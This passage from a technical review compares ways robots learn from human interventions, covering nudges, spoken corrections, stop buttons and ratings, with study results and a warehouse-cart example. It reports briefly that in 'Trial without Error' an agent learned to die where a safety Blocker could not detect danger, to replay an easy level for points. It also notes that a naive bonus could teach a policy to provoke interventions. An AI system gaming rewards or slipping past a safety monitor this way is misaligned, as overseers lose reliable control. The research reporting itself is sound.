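
The preview alone made little difference to success, and the paired training helped only when combined with the preview. Mixing the two kinds of takeover improved HG-DAgger but ruined the paired method. In practice, an operator who sometimes reacts late could produce this mixture.

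The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. HG-DAgger policies trained without it made 214 needless recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, in 120 successful episodes. Policies trained with it made 21. Late takeovers contain a lot of backing out of trouble, which the policy also learns to do.

### Wrong plans and human time

A few degrees of steering will not help a cart that has turned into the wrong aisle, because somebody has to stop it, back it out and choose another route. Welte and colleagues restrict their method to near misses for this reason, and Xu and colleagues recommend starting only when the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. The handle is designed to let a person influence the policy without fully overriding it, so a gentle push has limited effect.

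Nudges can also be hard to learn from when there are two good routes. Suppose a box has fallen in the middle of the aisle, and operators nudge the cart to the left of it in some episodes and to the right in others. A residual policy that predicts a single adjustment may learn the average, which would send the cart straight into the box. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy could perform poorly on tasks like this.

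Nudging also takes as much watching as a takeover. A person with a hand on a moving arm can do nothing else, and in the belt task the hand had to stay there for entire episodes. In the warehouse example, each takeover lasted twelve seconds after the operator noticed the problem. A two-second nudge from a hand already on the joystick would save ten of those seconds. Two corrections would save 20 seconds out of 660, or about 3%, but the operator would have to keep a hand on the joystick for the whole ten minutes.

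Few of these studies measured human time. Losey and colleagues recorded how long people spent pushing, and Wang and colleagues recorded how long people waited before the first correction, but neither study compared nudges with takeovers. Xu and colleagues counted episodes, as did Singh and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues reported the share of training data that came from corrections, which was similar with and without the preview.

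Xu and colleagues collected 50 episodes with each method, so if the episodes were about equally long, the robot learned more from nudges than from takeovers for about the same amount of human attention. Fewer nudged episodes might then have been enough to match the takeovers, which would save time, but the researchers did not test how many.

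## The case for corrections in words

Nudging requires a hand on the joystick or on the robot. An operator who sees the cart drifting could instead say "steer left", which requires only a microphone and little training. But a policy that maps camera images straight to steering commands does not take words as input, so supporters of language corrections build policies in which a short phrase can change the movement.

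### A phrase between the task and the movement

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, split a robot arm's policy into two levels. The upper level receives the camera image and the task, such as "close pistachio jar", and outputs a short phrase, such as "move arm left". The lower level receives the image, the task and the phrase, and outputs the movement. In symbols,

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

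where o is the observation, g the task, z the phrase and a the action, and π_h and π_l are the upper and lower levels. A correction replaces z with the person's own phrase. On the cart, it would work like this:

1. The upper level receives the camera image and the task "take the boxes to bay 4", and outputs "go straight".
2. The operator sees the cart drifting and types "steer left". The system passes this phrase to the lower level in place of "go straight".
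3. The lower level combines "steer left" with the image of the nearby shelf and steers at +3°.
4. The operator ends the correction, and the upper level goes back to choosing the phrases.
5. The system stores the image, the task and the phrase "steer left" as a training example.
6. Engineers retrain the upper level on such examples, mixed with the original data. The next time the cart drifts towards a shelf, the upper level should output "steer left" by itself.

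A takeover would have stored the angle of +3°, and a nudge would have stored the +5° that the operator added. The stored phrase contains no angle, because the lower level can already turn "steer left" into a suitable movement. Only the upper level has to change, and it chooses from far fewer phrases than there are possible movements. In RT-H, a single network serves as both levels, so Belkhale and colleagues also keep training it on the original demonstrations to stop the corrections from disturbing the lower level.

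The same phrase can produce different movements in different scenes, which would not be possible if each phrase triggered a fixed command. "Move arm forward" made the arm tilt slightly to grasp a napkin in one scene and angle downwards to avoid a cereal dispenser in another.

To learn these links, the lower level needs demonstrations with a phrase attached to every moment. Belkhale and colleagues found that when people labelled recordings afterwards, their wording was inconsistent and some labels were wrong. People often misjudged where one movement ended and the next began, or mistook the arm's direction because of the camera angle. A program now labels the recordings from the robot's record of its movements. It drops the small components of each movement and lists the rest in order of size, for example "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 different phrases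 without any human labelling.

### Typed phrases compared with takeovers

Belkhale and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on eight difficult tasks, including opening a pistachio jar and putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser. For the takeovers, a person used virtual-reality equipment to control an arm running RT-2, a policy with no phrase level. They then retrained RT-2 by intervention-weighted regression, which gives takeovers extra weight. For the language corrections, a person typed phrases or pressed shortcut keys while RT-H was running. The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes per task with each method and tested each policy ten times per task.

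| Policy and corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, takeovers | 25% | 13% |
| RT-H, phrases, retraining the upper level only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, phrases, retraining both levels | 40% | about 49% |

When a person could correct RT-H during the test, it succeeded almost every time. So most failures on these tasks came from choosing the wrong phrase rather than carrying it out badly.

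The comparison with takeovers is less clear than the table suggests, because the two methods differed in more than the use of words. RT-H started from a higher success rate. Belkhale and colleagues therefore compared changes in success, but a better policy also makes different mistakes, which may be easier to correct. The interfaces differed too, and a clumsy controller can spoil a takeover. Both datasets left out episodes that failed despite the corrections, though these also took up the operator's time. Collecting 30 successful episodes may therefore have required more attention with one method than with the other.

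Takeovers also do not usually make a policy worse. In Ai and colleagues' experiments, takeovers more than tripled average success. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that their takeovers failed because they had little data per task and retrained only once. They also suspect that the operator's movements differed too much from the original demonstrations. The fall from 25% to 13% is a difference of about ten trials out of the 80 run for each policy.

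The last two rows of the table make a fairer comparison, since both versions of RT-H started from the same policy and received the same kind of correction. Retraining the lower level as well made the result worse. During a correction, the person supplies only the phrase and the lower level produces the movements, so they contain its flaws. After training on these movements, the robot sometimes almost stopped moving once it had grasped the jar lid.

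One task also got worse when only the upper level was retrained. The robot would grasp an oatmeal packet and then get stuck repeating "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this phrase was too common in the corrections, and expect that adding "move arm up" as a follow-up would fix the problem. Because the system turns the image into a readable phrase before choosing a movement, an engineer can at least see which decision went wrong.

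### Two other tests from 2024

RT-H accepted only simple directions, but *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets people speak more freely to a two-armed robot, with corrections such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The person says "stop" and then gives the correction, which overrides the upper level. The system stores the phrase with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for the person's delay in stepping in. It then retrains the upper level on this data while the lower level stays frozen. The paper compares this retraining to HG-DAgger, with phrases as the actions.

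Their introduction reports a rise "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections, and from 15% to 45% after retraining. Their detailed results suggest that these are the smallest and largest gains, in percentage points, across the stages of three tasks:

| Task | Base policy, whole task | Gain per stage, live corrections | Gain per stage, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
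| Making trail mix from three ingredients | 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The base policy never packed all three items. The robot packed them in at least a quarter of the trials when a person corrected it, and in at least a fifth by itself after retraining. It also began to correct its own mistakes, for example by instructing the lower level to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again. On the trail mix task, much of the benefit disappeared once the person stopped helping.

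The people who gave these corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, which supports the claim that speech is easy to use. But the lower level first had to learn the phrases from demonstrations. Operators without that background recorded these too, saying aloud what they were about to do and then doing it by remote control. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction, so that a program could remove the mistake before each correction. The bag task alone involved about 1,200 different phrases. The later corrections needed no remote control only because people had already used it extensively to record the demonstrations.

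Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested verbal corrections on a vision-language-action model that generates text before it acts. The text contains a plan, the current step of that plan, the next movement and the positions of the gripper and objects. A person could interrupt once per episode with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the text to match the remark, and the robot kept the new version for five steps.

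On the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time without help. Zawalski and colleagues report that one correction raised this by 48%. If they mean percentage points, as they do for their other gains, the robot reached about 80%. Two models that acted without generating such text benefited less from one correction. The experiment measured only the immediate repair. The researchers did not train the robot on the corrections, so it could make the same mistake in the next episode.

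### Which failures a sentence can fix

Research from 2026 uses newer vision-language-action models, often without retraining them, and looks more closely at what words can achieve. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, ran two such models on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set. They sorted the instructions on which each model failed into four groups:

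| Failure | Share for each model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | 47% and 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row |
| Wrong object | 25% and 22% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
| Wrong distance or force | 23% and 22% | Reaches the right object but grasps too shallowly |
| Abandoned plan | 5% and 7% | Completes the first step and gives up on the second |

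The method is meant only for errors of distance or force. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and in later attempts a program adds that movement to the policy's action during the window. The policy does not change, and no upper level has to choose a phrase.

In simulation, retrying failed attempts with a correction succeeded in 65 of 139 cases on tasks from the training set and 33 of 328 on other tasks. Some of these retries might have succeeded without a correction, but Kwon and colleagues did not test that.

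Their results with a real arm are more convincing. After they moved the robot's base, the policy kept missing its grasps. A one-sentence correction for each failing run of ten trials raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in both tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one. The policy failed in all 30 trials of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. It could complete at most one step of either task, and the small movement added by a correction cannot supply the missing steps.

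A fixed correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. On one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, Kwon and colleagues applied the same correction to all 50 episodes. It rescued 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes. The method works best when the robot makes nearly the same error at nearly the same moment each time. One person sorted all the failures, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so other people might get worse results.

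Words can correct more kinds of failure than an added movement can. An added movement cannot express "the other bowl", but Zawalski and colleagues' operator could tell the robot where the screwdriver was, because that robot's text included object positions. Similarly, telling a cart in the wrong aisle to "go back and take the next aisle" might rescue it, if its upper level plans routes and its lower level can reverse.

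### Explaining a takeover in words

A takeover shows how the operator moved the robot but leaves open why. If the operator steers the cart away from a shelf of glassware, the policy may learn to avoid that shelf, all shelves or that stretch of the aisle. A sentence such as "stay clear of the glass" removes much of the ambiguity. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, collect both. A person takes over, corrects the robot and describes the correction in words. The system then proceeds as follows:

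1. A model trained on images and text picks out the objects that matter, and the system tracks their positions in three dimensions.
2. The model writes a small program that scores how undesirable the robot's behaviour is.
3. The system checks the program against the recording. The moments before the takeover have to score worse than the human's correction. If they don't, the model revises the program.
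4. In later runs, the program watches for the same problem. When the score passes a threshold, the policy proposes several movements and the system carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The score has the form

C = C_gate · (C_correction + λ · C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise, C_correction measures the fault, C_task rewards progress on the task, and λ sets the balance between them. For the glassware, C_gate might switch to 1 when the cart comes near the shelf, and C_correction might rise as the gap shrinks. The threshold comes from the lowest relevant score before any recorded takeover, so it depends on when people stepped in as well as on what they said.

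With three to six corrections per task on a real robot, this method completed an average of 61.0% of the task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many. In another test, the system learned from one correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented a collision every time.

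Bahety and colleagues used words alongside takeovers, so their results support explaining takeovers rather than giving them up. The comparison with HG-DAgger, which used the takeovers without the explanations, cannot show how much the words contributed, because HG-DAgger also learned from the takeovers in a different way. In simulation, their method had the advantage of predicting movements with the simulator's own physics. On a real robot, it depends on tracking the objects correctly. It does not represent contact forces, and it cannot help if none of the policy's proposed movements would solve the problem.

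### Misread words and slow words

A sensible instruction can make a robot perform worse. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, point out that two similar wordings can lead a vision-language-action model to behave very differently. They trained a language model to instruct a robot policy during the task, leaving the policy itself unchanged. In training, they tried 16 variations on each proposed sequence of instructions and kept the one that worked best. They also trained a predictor to estimate beforehand whether the new instructions would help.

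Across 10,000 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 70.93% of the time when it always followed the new instructions, and 75.96% when the predictor could reject them and keep the original instruction. The predictor needed careful calibration, which reduced the share of harmful new instructions it allowed from 38.92% to 9.31%. Jeong and colleagues guarantee a low rate of harm only in conditions like those used for calibration.

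A language model wrote these instructions after extensive practice with the robot. Someone calling out a correction in a warehouse will usually have practiced much less, though Jeong and colleagues did not test how well people give such instructions. Jeong and colleagues also note that no wording can produce a skill the policy lacks, such as pouring from a cup when the robot has learned only to pick things up and put them down.

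People's words can be ambiguous as well. In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), 12 people controlled a robot arm with a joystick, and spoken corrections changed what the joystick did. After "tilt down a little bit", pushing the stick changed the angle of the gripper. People completed more tasks with these corrections than without them, but some meant "tilt" and "rotate" from their own point of view and others from the robot's. "Left" is ambiguous in the same way if the cart is driving towards the operator, and the wrong reading would steer it into the shelf. The study's system also processed each phrase separately, so it could not interpret "no, the other way".

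Some of Cui and colleagues' participants used corrections for most of the task, moving the arm along one axis at a time, which can take longer than steering it directly. Belkhale and colleagues describe a similar problem when the arm overshoots a bowl after "move arm left". The operator can only type another phrase, which may make the process slower than a takeover. They saw this rarely on familiar tasks and expect it more often on unfamiliar ones. Shi and colleagues found that their robot was far from perfect even when a person chose the phrases, and concluded that further progress would have to come from the lower level.

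A person giving spoken corrections live has to watch the robot as much as a person nudging it, but Kwon and colleagues' written corrections could save time. Each took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials, or 4 to 8 seconds per trial, plus the time to watch a failure. But the robot has to fail before a person can write the correction, which is acceptable for a missed grasp but not for a collision with glassware.

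Live speech can also come too late. Suppose the cart moves at one metre per second, and the operator needs one second to notice the drift and two to say "steer left, away from the shelf". The cart will travel three metres before the sentence ends, and further while the system processes it. An operator with a hand already on the joystick could start steering after about one metre. Shi and colleagues' procedure reduces this risk by having the person say "stop" first. The halt gives the person time to describe the recovery, but the first protection against harm is then a stop signal.

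## The case for stop signals

When a person interrupts a robot, the timing alone shows that something has gone wrong. Supporters of stop signals argue that much of what a robot learns from a takeover comes from this timing, so a stop button may be enough. People can often see that a robot is making a mistake even when they could not steer it well themselves, and a button would record their judgement without their clumsy steering.

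*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learns to avoid situations where the driver has to step in may end up driving better than the driver did.

### Interruptions as a penalty

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives the agent a reward of

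r = −1 for the last step before an intervention, and r = 0 for every other step.

The person may also steer for a few steps afterwards, but the method does not assume they steer well. The program keeps all the data and searches for behaviour that avoids interventions.

Suppose the operator stops the cart close to the right-hand shelf. The program gives −1 to the cart's last action, and earlier actions also lose value because they led to the stop. Each step back in time multiplies the penalty by a discount factor, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.99. If the cart receives ten commands a second, a steering command five seconds before the last one has a value of about −0.99⁵⁰, or −0.61, provided that the cart always ends up at the shelf from there. If the cart sometimes recovers, the earlier command gets a smaller penalty, and more of the penalty goes to the later actions that decided the outcome.

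Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min( V* − V_judge, V* − V_steer ) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the expected return of the best policy, V_steer is that of the operator's own steering, and V_judge is that of the policy implied by the operator's sense of good driving. The operator tolerates an action unless it is worse than the alternative by more than δ. The learned policy's actions differ from those of the steering and judging policies at a rate of ε, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term contains only V* − V_steer, so an operator who judges well but steers badly could train a better policy with RLIF. The result assumes that the operator usually intervenes when an action is bad enough and usually doesn't otherwise.

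Most of the experiments used simulated experts. One policy supplied the expert's actions, and a separate value function determined when the expert intervened. The table gives averages over three levels of steering skill. The pen scores are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other two tasks matches a reference expert's performance.

| Task | RLIF, timing based on value | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
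|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking on two legs | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

The comparison with HG-DAgger favours RLIF because the interventions also differed in timing. For the DAgger methods, the expert intervened when the agent's action was too far from the expert's, even if the expert's action was poor.

In a further test on the walking task, the timing of interventions mattered more than the expert's skill. With an expert whose own walking scored about 20, the agent reached 103 when the value function used to time interventions came from a strong policy, but only 34 when it came from a weak one. With an excellent expert and the weak value function, agents averaged 79, with large differences between runs.

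Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials and to unfold a cloth in 95% of them. The peg task took six rounds and about 20 minutes. The operator took over with a 3D mouse instead of pressing a button, and the corrective movements went into the training data along with five demonstrations. The data therefore included examples of how to succeed, which a stop signal would not have provided. A navigation system that Kahn and colleagues built in 2020 came closer to a real stop signal. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the system learned to predict where a user would halt the robot and then avoided those states.

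### Marking states as bad or off limits

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning, described earlier for takeovers, can also learn from the timing of a stop. For a chosen window of w steps, it labels a state and action as

- bad, if an intervention follows within w steps;
- good, if the person leaves the agent alone.

The program fits its cost function to these labels. With only a stop, it has no corrective action to compare with the alternatives, so the cart would not learn whether to turn left by 3° or 30°.

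Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use an emergency stop to limit where the agent explores. Most tasks require only a small part of all possible states. A cart that has to deliver boxes down one aisle has no reason to visit the loading dock. Let Ŝ be the set of states in which the supervisor lets the agent continue. The training rules then become:

- If the next state is in Ŝ, the episode continues and the agent receives its normal reward.
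- If the next state is outside Ŝ, the episode ends and the agent receives no further reward.

Normal rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a stop, which takes away all later rewards, is the largest possible penalty. Stops also leave the agent fewer states to explore, and the exploration it needs typically scales with the square of the number of states. If stops rule out half the states, the agent may need only about a quarter as much exploration.

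The restriction can also rule out something useful. Ainsworth and colleagues show that the best policy inside Ŝ falls short of the expert by at most

H × Σ h(s), summed over the states outside Ŝ,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and these probabilities add up to 0.02. The loss is then at most 2 points out of a possible 100. If the expert never enters the excluded states, nothing is lost compared with the expert.

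Unlike RLIF, this method needs a separate reward for doing the task, because the stop only tells the agent where not to explore. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that pressing a large red button would be more natural for people than giving actions or scores, and perhaps less noisy, but their tests used automatic stops. They recorded which states an expert visited and stopped the agent when it entered a state the expert rarely or never visited. In a simulated game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, agents with automatic stops learned from far less experience and performed only slightly worse.

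The lake game restarts after a stop without extra work. If every episode ends as soon as the cart drifts, the cart gets no practice at recovering, which is also a problem with plain demonstrations.

### The cost of labelling every action

An older experiment used people who did little more than press a button. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues watched agents learn three Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalised the agent. It also recorded whether each action was blocked, and after about four and a half hours it used these records to train a second program, the Blocker, to take over from the person.

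The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames because the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level for more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

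Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time needed:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human judging. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days. A cart that rarely goes wrong has the same problem, since the operator may have to watch for hours to record a single stop.

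The Pong experiments also showed that a penalty cannot always replace the person or program that blocks the action. When the researchers penalised catastrophic actions but stopped blocking them, the agent never completely stopped taking them. Saunders and colleagues think that after a long period without catastrophes, the network forgot some of what it had learned about them, so the agent tried those actions again. An agent trained only to avoid stops could relapse in the same way after the operator has left.

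These games were slow enough for a person to judge each action before it took effect. The researchers also chose catastrophes the agent could still avoid at the last moment. They expected the method to be less useful for dangers that begin much earlier.

### Late stops blame the wrong actions

Suppose the cart makes a steering mistake and drifts for three seconds before the operator presses the button. A program that labels only the last half second as bad may penalize the cart for steering back. It will also label the original mistake as good, because the operator had not yet reacted. A three-second window would include the mistake, but at ten commands a second it would cover about 30 actions, most of them harmless.

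Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect late interventions to be common. Operators get distracted, and small errors may not be visible until they add up. As the policy improves, people may also wait to see whether it recovers on its own.

To measure the effect of delay, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size, each with a different average delay. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with medium delay and 3,343 with high delay. High delay also led to about three times as many terminations as low delay. A program played the expert because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. The test therefore isolates the effect of delay on takeover training, but it does not measure how late real people are or test a stop button.

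*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) studied when real people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the researchers compared their interventions with the estimates of a well-trained value function. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people intervened, but progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed in the steps before an intervention. This undermines RLIF's assumption that people react to individual bad actions.

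Stalled progress was still only a rough guide to when people would step in. On new data, a rule based on it caught 61% of the moments when people were in control, and about 18% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%, and about 11% of its predictions were correct.

Four people also supervised training with six methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps, so success with simulated experts may not carry over to real people. The result does not prove that RLIF cannot learn from real people, because the training runs were short and another reinforcement-learning method, which lacks RLIF's penalty, also failed.

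A stop button has a further weakness if people often intervene because the robot is doing nothing. Under RLIF's reward, a cart standing still in the middle of the aisle gets zero, the highest possible reward, unless the operator objects. An operator with a joystick can take over and drive on, but a button that halts the cart is no use when the cart has already stopped, unless the system also accepts presses as complaints about inactivity.

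### Asking how late the stop was

Zhu and colleagues' answer to delay is a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions. They assume that an operator mentally adds up the robot's recent errors and intervenes when the total exceeds the operator's current tolerance, α:

Σ c*(s, a) > α, summed over the last w steps,

where c* is the operator's own sense of how bad each action is. An attentive operator has a low tolerance and steps in early, while a distracted one has a high tolerance and steps in late. People find it hard to give the delay in seconds, so after each intervention they choose one of four levels:

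1. The agent has made a minor mistake.
2. It has made a serious mistake and will crash within ten steps, has slowed down substantially, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless someone acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the person took control too late to prevent it.

The program then compares pairs of recorded segments. It ranks segment i as worse than segment j if i ended in an intervention, j did not, and α_i is at least as high as α_j. Suppose the operator stopped the cart in one segment at tolerance 3 and let another segment pass at tolerance 2. The first segment's errors must have added up to more than 3 and the second's to no more than 2, so the first was worse. If the stop had come at tolerance 1 and the segment without a stop at tolerance 3, the totals could have been 1.5 and 2.5, or 2.5 and 1.5, so the program does not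 rank such a pair.

Next, it learns a cost for each individual action. If C_i and C_j are the total learned costs of the two segments, the model gives the probability that i was worse as

e^(C_i) / ( e^(C_i) + e^(C_j) ).

Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities agree with the comparisons. An action that occurs in many segments without a stop should get a low cost, even if it sometimes comes just before one. Bad steering that repeatedly leads to stops should get a high cost.

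People supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. These are the shares of test runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The large gain on the highway came with more than 2,200 interventions, compared with about 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection. Zhu and colleagues also used extra highway runs without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically received level 4. Without those runs, the rate was 0.50. Crashes do no harm in a simulator, but a warehouse could not let its robots crash to collect the same data.

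The delay labels also had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers replaced people's own ratings with the tolerance level they had planned for each run, the highway rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. That was still better than HG-DAgger, but an operator would have to rate every intervention to get the full benefit. At three seconds each, 2,200 ratings would take nearly two hours. The operator could do this after the session if the recordings, or their memory of the interventions, were clear enough.

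These results do not show that stops alone are enough, because the data also contain expert actions. The policy imitates what the expert did after taking control. The program also adds random changes to those actions and trains the cost function to assign higher costs to larger changes. When the cost function learned only from the comparisons between segments, 99% of the highway runs ended in a crash or one of the other failures, even though the policy still imitated the expert.

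### Predicting when a person would intervene

An agent can also learn to predict an intervention and steer away from it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, did this with WHIRL, a system for a robot hand with 16 joints. Alongside a residual policy, WHIRL trains a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. For each proposed action, the world model contributes the score

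J = r − 1.0·d − 0.4·p − 1.0·u

where r is the predicted reward, d the probability that the episode will end, p the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step, and u the model's uncertainty. The penalty on p discourages the policy from entering situations in which the operator would probably step in.

In RLIF, the agent's only goal is to avoid interventions. WHIRL keeps its prediction of human takeovers out of its estimate of long-term task reward, so an operator who is nervous about a harmless movement can still influence which action the robot chooses, but does not change what counts as success.

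Yin and colleagues compared WHIRL with a similar system that also learned from takeovers but had no world model:

| Task | Without world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Picking up a LEGO piece | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Picking and placing an object | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Opening a drawer | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing it | 12/20 | 17/20 |

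On the simple drawer task, humans controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the other system. To test the takeover prediction separately, the researchers set its weight to zero on two tasks. The robot then took longer to reach the point where it needed almost no help. They did not report success rates for this version, so the table shows the benefit of the whole world model, not the takeover prediction alone.

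One operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running. Each method had only one training run per task, and a different random seed (the starting point for the random choices made during training) could have given a noticeably different result. The evidence is weakest for the two drawer tasks, where the differences are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even before correcting for testing five tasks.

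The operator followed a strict rule of intervening only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or was losing its grip. Ordinary operators would probably be less consistent, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a more cautious person might require recalibration. The operator pressed a foot pedal to begin each intervention, but then took full control with a 3D mouse and a sensor glove. As in RLIF's robot tests, the training data included both the operator's movements and the timing of the interventions.

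### Finding the way out after a stop

Teegavarapu and colleagues found more evidence that people's corrections are often poor. They estimated that people's actions during interventions led to paths about 3.2 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the recorded corrections, the robot ended up further from its goal. Still, depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of corrections, so discarding the corrections would also discard useful information.

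Q-OIL treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It gives a bonus to the actions the human took, so the policy becomes more likely to try similar ones. If a person steers a cart away from a shelf, the cart tries that direction more often, but it can still find a better angle through practice. The bonus has less influence as the person intervenes less.

A naive version of this would backfire. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier actions, so the cart might learn to drift towards the shelf in order to trigger an intervention and collect the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions:

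Q_task = task reward + γ × next Q_task

Q_bonus = task reward + bonus + γ × next Q_task

The policy chooses actions using Q_bonus. Because both estimates use Q_task to value future steps, the bonus applies to the human's action but does not spread to the mistakes that led up to it. In a simulated test without this separation, performance got worse as the bonus grew.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to train adjustments to a vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared it with a method that combined imitation of the human's corrections with reinforcement learning but gave no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, and the other method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in seven of ten trials, compared with three of ten for the other method. During training on the backpack task, the operator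 took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method.

A stop button gives Q-OIL nothing to reward, because the person never demonstrates how to recover. None of these experiments compared a stop signal alone with a takeover on the same task, using the same amount of human time.

A stop can even take longer than a takeover. In the warehouse example, a takeover lasts 13 seconds, from noticing the drift to handing back control. A stop takes 32 seconds if the operator needs one second to notice the drift, one to press the button and 30 to walk over and push the cart back to the start of the aisle. It saves time only if the cart can recover by itself. If the operator frees the cart with the joystick, the system might as well record the movement as a correction.

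## The case for ratings and preferences

Supporters of ratings and preferences argue that judging how well a cart drove takes much less skill than steering it out of trouble after it halts, so this feedback needs neither controls nor trained operators. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) give the example of a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly but may not take one to judge. They add that a trainer sometimes knows an agent did badly without knowing why, and can then press "bad" but could not give useful advice.

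*Deep TAMER* (2017) tested this on a bowling video game. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then rated an agent for 15 minutes while it learned. Every agent ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer's average, but the trainers were beginners at the game.

### Predicting the trainer's rating

*Deep TAMER* builds on TAMER, the method that Knox and Stone introduced. The trainer has two keys, one for good and one for bad, and the agent learns to predict which actions will earn approval:

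1. The agent acts, and the trainer presses a key or does nothing.
2. After a press, the program compares the rating with the one it had predicted for that state and action, and corrects its prediction. Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or be satisfied.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

An operator who rates a turn towards the shelf as bad has already thought of the collision that would follow, so the agent can treat the rating as a judgment of what the cart has just done, without adding up future ratings. RLIF, by contrast, has to pass its penalty back through many earlier steps.

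The program still has to allow for reaction time. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a steep hill, choosing an action about every 0.15 seconds. Nobody can rate individual actions at that speed, so the program spread each rating evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press.

Nine people also used ratings to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The four other learning methods that Knox and Stone list had reached about five lines or none by then, but the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. On the hill task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

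### Ratings that change as the agent improves

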